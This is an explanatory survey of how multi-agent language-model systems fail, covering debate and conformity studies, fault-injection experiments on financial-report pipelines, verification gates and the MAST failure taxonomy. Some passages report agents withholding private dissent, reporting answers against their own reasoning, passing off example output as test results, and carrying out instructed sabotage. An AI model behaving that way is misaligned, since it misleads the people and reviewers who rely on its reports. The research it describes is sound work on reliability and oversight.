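Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to that answer's count. After reading the others' answers, it adds one to the matching count for each answer it read.

Suppose an agent has *n* counts, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and reads *m* answers that are each right with average probability *p*. Its expected share for the right answer is then

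(*np* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*) = *p*.

An agent with three of its five counts on the right answer, for example, expects three of the next five answers it reads to be right. It would then have six out of ten, still 60%. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. A particular discussion can drift toward or away from the truth, but on average the share of correct belief stays the same.

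The final vote can still become less accurate, because as the agents converge, their errors become less independent and voting cancels out fewer of them. This could lower Qwen's arithmetic score from 99% toward the 81% that a single copy achieved. The score actually fell to 67%, which suggests that agents also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them, and that each agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as it is. Under these assumptions, agents gain nothing on average by talking, but this doesn't prove that arguments are useless.

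### When three of five agents begin wrong

Suppose five agents read a cleaning contract to find how many visits a month it covers. Two find the clause and correctly answer ten. The other three take the number from the invoice and answer twelve, so a vote at this point gives twelve.

Each agent reads the others' answers and has one chance to change its own. In a group that follows the majority, agents in the minority switch 60% of the time and agents in the majority 10% of the time. In a group that follows the evidence, agents with the wrong answer switch 60% of the time and agents with the right answer 10% of the time, however popular each answer is.

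The evidence-following group will most likely recover. There is an 81% chance (0.9²) that both agents who found the clause keep their answer, and a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) that at least one of the other three joins them. The chance that both happen is 76%, and less likely combinations raise the group's chance of a correct vote to 88%. By the same calculation, the majority-following group has a 6% chance.

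| First answers | Vote without discussion | After discussion, following the majority | After discussion, following the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five wrong | 0% right | 6% right | 88% right |
| Three of five right | 100% right | 94% right | 94% right |

The two groups do equally well when the first majority is right, because the majority and the evidence then support the same answer. A developer who tests a group chat mainly on easy cases therefore can't tell which kind of group it is. For the majority-following group, discussion adds 6 points in the first row and subtracts 6 in the second, so it helps overall only if three-to-two majorities are wrong more often than right.

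### Agents that give up right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of questions. The groups' votes were less accurate after debate than before it in 21 of the 30 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. On general exam questions, the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two agents using the weaker Mistral model fell from 40% to 28%. Agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

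Those agents also read one another's reasoning, so a persuasive bad argument may have swayed them as much as being outnumbered did. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) removed the arguments by having four small open models answer a question, see only the answers of six invented peers, and answer again. Models gave up a right answer 16% of the time when the peers were split and 63% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had less effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 33% to 52%.

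The paper's title overstates this difference. In the split group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the comparison already favored the right answer. The rates were closer when peers were unanimous, at 63% misled and 52% corrected, and the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The models also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18% of its right answers and corrected 5% of its wrong ones.

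More capable agents seem harder to sway. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that usually solved the tasks alone conformed to the group 10% of the time. The paper contrasts this with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, where a unanimous group misjudged the length of lines. Yet each model conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest, where an independent opinion would be most valuable.

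### Dissent that never reaches the group

Discussion can help most when agents know different things. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models on tasks in which the clues were spread across the group. In each round, an agent posted a recommendation and at most one of its clues. The researchers also asked it the same question separately, telling it that nobody would see the answer. They counted dissent as withheld when an agent's separate answer disagreed with the majority but the agent then posted the majority's answer.

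Their mathematical model predicts that a small correct minority will grow only if agents withhold dissent less often than

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

Here *a* is the probability that an agent posting the majority's answer also adopts it privately, and *γ* is the net correction rate, which describes how strongly visible disagreement moves agents toward the right answer. When *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the limit is about 55%. Above that limit, a few correct agents can't bring the group to the right answer, although a larger number might.

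As the model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Surprisingly, turning off step-by-step reasoning also helped. Reasoning models dissented more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only the clues that supported their own answer.

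Telling agents to be honest can't solve all of this. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents always state their private answer, the gain rose for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The others, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

### Teams that don't follow their best member

A group can also hear the right answer and still settle on a worse one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 objects by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. One agent on each team had the expert reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The teams' rankings had about 80% more error than that agent's own, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. In the transcripts, the other agents often proposed a compromise, such as moving an object halfway toward the expert's position. Teams that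 compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising also protected the teams, so an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

On five benchmarks with definite answers, the paper reports that teams fell short of their best member by 6% to 41%. "Best member" here means whichever agent happened to be right on each question, which nobody could know in advance. Compared with the best single model, the teams did much less badly:

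| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

With 100 questions per benchmark, only the last difference between the team and the best single model is large. The team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks when the researchers told it which agent had the most expertise on each question. The agents could therefore use expertise to some extent, but a deployed team seldom has such reliable information about who has it. These teams included models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whereas most of the other debate experiments used much older or smaller models.

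### What agreement tells a reviewer

Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each is right 70% of the time. If they answer independently and all agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If one answers and the other four repeat it, they also all agree but are right only 70% of the time. The final messages look the same in both cases, so a person approving a payment should treat agreement among agents that have read one another's messages as weak evidence. Even agents that answer separately can all be wrong for the same reason.

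An agent's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it had a good reason to change its answer, either. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents judging a claim about spiders. Four of them began with the right answer, but by the third round the group had settled on the wrong one. One agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% in the wrong one. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, however, models that followed a unanimous group became slightly less confident than those that revised their answers after seeing a split group. A reviewer learns more by asking what changed an agent's mind, because an agent that quotes the contract gives the reviewer evidence to check, which "I agree with the other agents" does not.

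### Remedies for false agreement

Collecting answers before discussion takes little extra work, and most debate experiments already do it. Pappu and colleagues did too, but their final vote counted only the answers after discussion. The first answers help if the workflow votes on them, as Choi and colleagues' results favor, or shows them to a person, who can then see which agents changed their answers. None of these studies tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they see the first answers. In Microsoft's group chat, only the first speaker's answer is independent, so a developer who wants independent answers from every agent would have to run them concurrently before opening the chat.

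Mixing different models in a debate has had uneven results. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the score of a group with one agent of each model by about 6 points on exam questions and 3 on school mathematics, but lowered it by about 1 on common-sense questions. Adding a weak model to a stronger pair often made debate harmful. Choi and colleagues tested a weaker form of variety, giving copies of one model different roles. Two rounds of debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84% to 82%) but lower on school mathematics (80% to 94%).

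Changing the instructions has also had mixed results. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for correct answers, but this did not make them give up fewer correct answers. Qu and colleagues found that asking models to reflect before a final answer made them less likely to change their answers, even when they were wrong. Choi and colleagues instead changed the procedure so that agents who agreed with the majority kept their answers. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

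A manager that can open the contract might do more, because it could bring in evidence from outside the conversation, but none of these debate experiments tested one. The central agent in Choi and colleagues' study saw only the other agents' answers, and its groups did worse than a single agent. Another of their tests suggests how much a perfect checker could add. When an agent's answer matched the answer key, the program kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen then averaged 83% after five rounds, compared with 77% for the vote. A real manager has no answer key, so it could approach that result only where its sources settle the question and it reads them correctly.

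## Experiments that insert errors on purpose

In most debate experiments, the agents make their own mistakes, so it is hard to tell how far any one mistake spreads. To find out, researchers insert an error at a known point in a workflow, such as a wrong number of visits in the reader's message, and record what each later agent does with it. Engineers call this method fault injection and used it on computer hardware long before language models existed.

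Records of ordinary runs show which errors and failures occur together, but not reliably which errors cause the failures. Suppose an office's records show wrong payments on 60% of the invoices that the reader misread and on 20% of the rest. Part of that gap may come from blurred scans, which can mislead the matcher as well as the reader. To isolate the effect of a misreading, the office could run 100 invoices twice, once untouched and once with a false number of visits inserted after the reader's turn. If it pays the right amount on 90 invoices in the untouched runs and on 50 in the altered ones, the false number accounts for the 40-point drop, apart from chance.

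A language model can give different answers to the same input, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran every version of a task three times. They also sent the clean messages through the same intercepting software, which left them unchanged. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods using the same tasks, schedule of faults and definition of success.

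In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) insert errors by changing an agent's instructions, rewriting its output before it reaches the recipient, or repeating and misdirecting messages. Rewriting an output gives the researcher the most control over what goes wrong, because an agent told to make mistakes may make different ones each time, or none.

### How a false figure became an approved report

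Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked false figures through a sequential pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher copies figures from companies' official filings, an Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a Writer turns them into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the Researcher sees the filings.

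In their example, the Researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The Writer describes serious cost pressure and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which has nothing to compare this with, approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

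An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true figure, costs would have fallen by about 4%, so the Writer explained a rise that never happened. The example seems to be an illustration rather than a case from the experiment, because its false figure is only 13% too high and the experiment changed amounts by at least 15%.

A program altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output on 140 questions about real filings, raising or lowering amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output without access to the filings. Separately, a program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

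| Output checked | Model judge | Comparison with the right figures | Detected by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell most, by 11.6 points, when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 errors in the final report, though at least one method detected each error at some stage. Singh and Pawar state that every error was detectable after the first stage, but they report a figure of 97.7% for that stage.

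The table probably overstates how well the pipeline hides errors, because its percentages count all 346 altered figures at every stage, including any that the writer left out to stay within 500 words. In a later experiment with a different model running the pipeline, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report when nobody checked it. If the same share remained here, the judge flagged about 84% of the remaining errors (50.9 out of 60.7), more than after the first stage. The share that remained here was probably higher, since the comparison program alone detected 67.1%. Still, the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% combines errors that became harder to detect with errors that disappeared. An altered figure can also do harm after it disappears, because a growth rate calculated from it may remain.

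A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the Researcher's output to four other models, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen missed about 14% of the false dollar amounts, compared with 2% of the false percentages. Without the filings, a model can only judge whether a number is plausible, and a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are. The study doesn't report how often the models flagged correct figures, so it's unclear how much checking a person would have to do to benefit from these warnings.

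### Gates after every handoff

Singh and Pawar then tested whether automatic verification gates could stop the errors. They ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash: one without checks, one with a single check after the last agent, and one with a gate after every handoff. The gates were ordinary programs that compared each number with reference values and allowed a difference of 2% for rounding. When a gate found a wrong number, it attached a correction for the next agent to use.

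| | No check | Check at the end | Gates after every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any altered figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates caught 266 of the 346 errors and wrongly rejected a correct value only once. In 87 of those 266 cases, however, the false figure disappeared but the later agents didn't replace it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. About a quarter of the errors were corrected even without a gate. The study doesn't explain why, but the right figure may also have appeared elsewhere in the Researcher's text.

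Singh and Pawar conclude from the 42-point difference between the gates and the end check that the timing of a check matters more than having one at all. But the checks differed in more than timing, since the gates could get an error corrected and the end check could only flag it. The end check could not change the report, so the 2.3-point difference between it and no check is presumably random variation. Xie and colleagues' gate also achieved little when it could detect false claims but not block them.

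The same problem affects the quality scores. Singh and Pawar attribute a 0.51-point drop to the gates, but they measure it against the end check. Compared with the unchecked pipeline, the drop is 0.23 points, which is less than the 0.28-point gap between the two versions that wrote their reports in the same way. The evaluator also scored only consistency, so a fluent report based on a false figure lost no points.

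A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back for correction. Early correction would probably still do better, because replacing $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion in a finished report leaves the 8.3% increase and the supply chain story in place, and an agent would have to redo the analysis as well. The experiment can't measure the size of this advantage.

The gates are also a best case because they had the reference answers. A company that already had the correct figures would have little need for the Researcher. A realistic gate could search the filing for each number, which should work for copied figures but not for a growth rate that the filing doesn't state.

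### Why the escape rates can't be multiplied

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive a series of gates. They multiply the shares that the three gates failed to catch:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The formula is valid only if the gates miss errors independently, but here they caught largely the same ones. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later two caught only about five more. The remaining 23.1%, or 80 errors, escaped every gate, which is more than twice the formula's result.

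Only 56 errors, or 16.2%, were still in the final report, probably because agents dropped some of the uncaught figures, as they did in the unchecked pipeline. The formula comes fairly close to 16.2% partly by luck, since it ignores the overlap between the gates and the errors that disappear without being caught. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that agents had reformatted, but this explanation doesn't account for the overlap.

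They read the third gate's 89.3% miss rate as a sign that errors are nearly impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative. This rate is again calculated from all 346 errors, although only 24.6% were still present when the Writer had finished. If a gate can catch only errors that are still in the text, the approximate detection rates are as follows.

| Gate after | Altered figures still present | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those present |
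|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Detection still gets worse after the Writer, but by much less than the published rates suggest. The errors that got that far may also have been harder to catch from the start.

Every error in this experiment began with the Researcher, so the gate right after the Researcher was bound to look the most valuable. The advice to put the first gate there makes sense for errors in copied figures, but that gate can't catch errors the Analyst makes later, such as dividing two correct figures the wrong way round.

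### Predicting spread from each agent's response

Singh and Pawar's formula describes only a straight chain. Yu and colleagues insert errors and predict the effect on a whole workflow from how each agent responds. They ran clean and altered versions of the same questions through six workflows: a sequential pipeline, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback and a mesh of connected agents. The questions require combining facts from several documents.

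An observer model compares the clean and altered versions of each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: factual mistakes, invented claims, departures from the source and irrelevance. The method, called REPA, uses these comparisons to estimate how strongly an agent's input is affected by changes at the source and in earlier agents' outputs, and how strongly its output is affected by changes in its input.

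With only one kind of error, each estimate is a multiplier. In an invented example, a false number of visits changes the reader's output by 0.3. The matcher's input changes by 80% of that, and its output by half as much as its input, so the link from reader to matcher has a strength of 0.4. Suppose the payer reads both agents, with a link of 0.2 from the reader and 0.5 from the matcher. The predicted change in the payer's output is the sum over both paths:

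0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12.

With four kinds of error, the multipliers become tables, because a factual mistake in the input can also make the output irrelevant. The general formula is

*ŷ* = *C* (*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ) *M B z*,

where *z* is the change at the source, *B* carries it into the agents that receive it directly, *M* holds the agents' responses and *W* the links between agents. Each power of *W* adds the paths with that many links, up to the longest path, *L*, and *I* stands for no link at all. *C* selects the final output.

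Yu and colleagues estimated the tables on one set of questions and made predictions for another. Across three Qwen models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A regression directly from the source to the final output, which ignores the steps in between, reached 0.47. The method was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of about 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25. A developer could therefore use the method to find out which arrangement is more vulnerable, but could hardly use it to estimate how much damage an error will do.

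Part of its advantage may come from using information about where the error entered. The direct regression used the same coefficients for errors given to all agents and errors given to a single agent, although their effects differ greatly. When all agents that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. This is experimental evidence that common-cause errors do far more harm than isolated ones. The effect also varied between workflows. With the oldest of the three models, shared errors reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

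The estimates can also help a developer choose where to intervene. On clean questions, Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one agent that the method had selected. Accuracy was an average of 19 points higher than in runs without the documents, and token use was 16% higher. Most of this gain may come from the documents rather than the choice of agent. A comparison with other agents gives better evidence for the selection. Giving the same documents to the agents at the start of the workflow used more tokens and led to lower accuracy with all three models. Giving them to every agent was clearly better with one model and about as good with the other two, but giving them only to the selected agent used 55–60% as many tokens.

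In another test, a disabled agent returned only a notice that its result was unavailable. The method identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agents whose own output had changed. That could reduce the time a person spends reading traces, but a missing result is much easier to recognize than a plausible wrong figure.

All these measurements depend on the observer. In the prediction tests, its input included information about the inserted error and an instruction not to treat that information as evidence. The observer was therefore not blind to the error, and may have reported larger differences where it expected them.

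### Faulty agents in different topologies

Earlier work compared topologies by making one agent unreliable. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested two linear, two flat and two hierarchical systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted mistakes directly into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion instead gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

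The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of topology. In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of several working on the same problem, and a judge or critic also saw the other agents' versions, while in the linear systems the faulty agent was the only programmer. One linear and one flat system handled only programming, where errors caused the largest drop (22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation). This may also have made those two topologies look worse.

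Zhou and colleagues later found almost the reverse ranking in more than 29,000 runs on web, office and programming tasks. They inserted communication faults, such as lost, incomplete or altered messages. The two studies use the same names for different arrangements.

| Name | Arrangement in Huang and colleagues | Average drop | Arrangement in Zhou and colleagues | Success despite a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
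| Linear or sequential | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% | Planner, worker, verifier and decision agent in a chain | 3.3% |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages in both directions | 10.5% | The same chain, plus a direct link from the worker to the decision agent | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | A judge or critic sees several agents' versions | 5.5% | A supervisor with one worker | 3.2% |

Both winning arrangements give the deciding agent another source of information that the fault doesn't affect. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by moving the fault. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the extra link raised the success rate by about 66 points. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence, the link changed the rate by less than one point, because both paths lacked the same information. For the invoice office, this suggests the payer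 should receive the original invoice as well as the matcher's summary.

A loop can also provide a second source. In one set of 110 runs without the extra link, a page of data was lost while an agent was still working through a website. The agent later received another page in 82 runs, of which 74 succeeded, and the other 28 runs all failed. But repeating a message doesn't help if the copy contains the same error. In another test, a check that fetched fresh evidence rescued all 18 runs of a chain when only the first message was corrupted, and none when the replacement was corrupted too.

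The very low success rates partly reflect strict scoring. In many tasks, a run counted as a success only if the required evidence had reached the deciding agent. Zhou and colleagues describe a run that ended with the right answer but counted as a failure because three fields of evidence were missing. The verifier had accepted the incomplete message. Among failures caused by incomplete messages, 76% gave no immediate warning, compared with none of the failures in which the worker's evidence never arrived.

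People who check only the results can also miss errors in runs that succeed. In one test of the chain with the extra link, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted faulty evidence.

Better models don't necessarily solve these problems. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, switching to another of the three models rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the extra link rescued 19–27%. Jia and colleagues report that more advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they follow instructions more strictly. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that instructions to make mistakes reduced performance by 11% with GPT-3.5 and 18% with GPT-4o. This shows that GPT-4o was better at carrying out sabotage, but it doesn't show that its ordinary mistakes spread further.

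Checking by other agents worked well in a small team of programming agents that worked in sequence. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that could correct all messages. The team solved 76% of problems before one agent became faulty, 43% afterwards, and 75% with both measures in place. Jia and colleagues also favor checking and revision. In their tests, designs with feedback loops neutralized over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

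### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

Inserted errors sometimes improve the result, which shows how unnatural they can be. Huang and colleagues describe adding an obvious mistake to a program that already contained a subtler one. Another agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, and the programmer fixed both. A single natural mistake might not have triggered that review.

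A program that changes one number also leaves the surrounding text unchanged. If the reader's message gives twelve visits at 400 euros and a total of 4,800, changing only the total creates a contradiction that later agents can find. An agent that misreads the number of visits may calculate a total that matches its mistake. Other agents running on the same model may also find the mistake plausible, since models tend to share errors. For both reasons, experiments could make errors look easier to catch than they are. Large alterations could have the same effect. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they didn't test changes below 5%, which their gates would catch less often.

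Some inserted errors may rarely arise from the cause they are meant to imitate. Zhou and colleagues also disrupted the network the agents ran on and found that no agent ever accepted a message altered by corrupted data packets, because networks detect and resend damaged data. Altered content is still a realistic danger, but it is more likely to come from a model or faulty software.

Researchers also choose where errors begin. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) inserts them at random steps, but in a collection of real failed runs the decisive errors tended to come early. The paper therefore also tests sets in which most errors fall in a particular third of the run. It labels the inserted error as the decisive one whenever the altered run fails, although some of those runs might have failed anyway. *Aegis* (2025) reduces this risk by altering runs that had succeeded, and has produced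 9,533 failed runs with known causes this way. Its collection therefore leaves out tasks the agents couldn't solve, where natural errors are probably most common.

None of these experiments measures how often agents make errors, because the researchers choose how many errors to insert. If an altered figure gets through the gates 16% of the time, the number of false figures in a company's reports still depends on how often its agents get figures wrong.

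An experiment can also start from an error the agents made themselves. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes *DoVer*, a method that takes a failed run, changes an intermediate result that may have caused the failure and checks whether the failure disappears. If correcting the matcher's verdict leads to the right payment, the original verdict probably caused the wrong one. Like inserting an error, this tests causation, but someone first has to find a likely cause in the trace.

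## Studies of failed runs

Some researchers collect traces of ordinary runs, read them and sort the failures into types. Unlike experiments that insert errors chosen in advance, this method shows what goes wrong when nobody interferes. Traces can reveal problems that are not visible in the final answer, such as an agent that worked out the solution but never passed it on.

### From traces to categories

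In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) began with 150 traces from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and six experts each spent over 20 hours on them. The experts labeled each failure without a preset list of categories, compared the labels across systems, and continued until further traces produced no new types of failure. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory.

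Categories are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. Three annotators therefore labeled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with 15 traces in all, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high, but they had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. A newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less often. On traces from two systems that were not used to develop the categories, agreement was 0.79.

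The collection then grew to 1,642 traces from seven systems, too many to label by hand, so OpenAI's model o1 labeled them. In a test, o1 matched the experts on 94% of labels. But because most failure types are absent from most runs, the published error rates imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were not in the experts' labels.

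### Fourteen types of failure

The result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. The table shows each type's share of all failures in the collection, with invented examples from the invoice office.

| Group | Failure type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | The payer sends dollars instead of euros | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | The query agent approves the invoice itself | 1.5% |
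| | Repeating finished steps | The reader extracts the same figures again | 15.7% |
| | Losing conversation history | The matcher's context no longer includes the manager's reply | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | The agents keep discussing a settled invoice | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Restarting the conversation | The agents begin again halfway through | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | The matcher guesses which contract applies | 6.8% |
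| | Drifting from the task | The agents start comparing cleaning companies | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | The reader sees the note about the telephone order but doesn't mention it | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | The payer disregards the matcher's objection | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | The matcher works out that ten visits are due but reports twelve | 13.2% |
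| Verification and ending (23.5%) | Ending too early | The run ends before the manager has answered | 6.2% |
| | No check, or an incomplete one | Nobody compares the total with the contract | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect check | A checker compares them and approves the wrong total | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe how failures divide among the types, not how many runs contain each type. A single run can have several failures.

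The figures also depend on which systems the researchers chose. More than 40% of the runs came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, both of which write software. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of the taxonomy, based on just over 200 traces, in which misalignment between agents made up 36.9% of failures rather than 32.4%. All the runs were attempts at test tasks, so none of these figures is an estimate for working offices. Cemri and colleagues also looked at Manus, a commercial product, but couldn't include it because its operator may not give users the full traces.

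Other kinds of workflow need different failure categories. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private contexts and may work for different people. It adds failures that MAST lacks, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs. It also leaves out repeated steps, the most common type in MAST, because it treats them as a problem for agents that share one process. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to fit three forecasting failures into MAST. One fits the verification group well, because later agents in a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. Another, in which agents settled on a midpoint, doesn't match any single type.

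### What the traces look like

In a trace from the system-design group, two AG2 agents couldn't end a run on a mathematics problem about ribbon. The problem didn't give the amount of ribbon or the size of the bows. One agent correctly replied that it couldn't be solved without more information, but the other told it to continue and put the answer in a box. The first agent repeated that it needed more information and received the same instruction again. The agents' agreed way of reporting an answer didn't cover problems that couldn't be solved, and they had no other agreed way to report this.

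Agents can also spend a run repeating themselves while they are still looking for a solution. HyperAgent, a programming system, has a planner that directs agents for searching, editing and running code. In one trace, the planner wrote the same plan twice and the search agent proposed the same search twice. The agents never reproduced the fault they were supposed to fix, and the planner finally decided to wait for the user.

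One trace in the group of failures between agents comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor directs a separate agent for each of several simulated apps. The phone agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins kept failing until the task failed. Either agent could have prevented this with one sentence, so it makes little sense to attribute the failure to one agent's lack of skill.

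Passing information on doesn't help if the recipient ignores it. In another trace, an agent calculated that a painter needed 14 more hours to finish a building, then reviewed a second agent's solution, which gave the correct answer of 49. The first agent confirmed that 49 was correct but objected to a nonexistent calculation error, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and submitted 14 again. A person who saw only that a review had taken place would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

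The boundaries between failure types are less clear in practice than in the table. A search agent in HyperAgent found the cause of a software fault and wrote a repair in its private notes, but sent the planner only the file name and some code. The planner then began to investigate how to fix the fault. Cemri and colleagues label the search agent's failure as acting against its own reasoning, but it also fits their definition of withheld information. The 0.85% for withheld information may therefore be too low. Annotators can also recognize this failure only if the trace shows that the agent had the information.

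MetaGPT's attempt at a chess program is a good example of the verification group. The excerpt of its code contains movement rules for pawns and a note to add the other pieces. The tests check that a knight, bishop, rook, queen and king can each make one legal move, but not that the program refuses illegal ones, so a program that let every piece move anywhere could pass. In a HyperAgent trace, the agent assigned to run tests wrote that its output was "just an example", but the planner still thanked it for the test results.

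A run can succeed despite an incorrect check. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and their percentages imply that an incorrect check appeared in 4 of 22 successful runs and 10 of 38 failed ones. They call some other failures more "fatal" because these appeared only in failed runs. But two of these, not knowing when to stop and withholding information, appeared in only 4 and 2 runs, which is too few to support a ranking.

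### Repairs

Cemri and colleagues tested whether better design would help by changing two systems while keeping the underlying models the same. In AG2, they rewrote the instructions to require a check of each solution and to provide an answer for unsolvable problems, which would have ended the ribbon conversation. Separately, they replaced the two agents with a solver, a programmer and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the run.

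For ChatDev, the new instructions let only senior agents end a discussion and told the tester to look for unusual cases. The new topology added a loop that ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or when the loop reached a limit.

| System and test | Original | New instructions | New topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
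| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short programming exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

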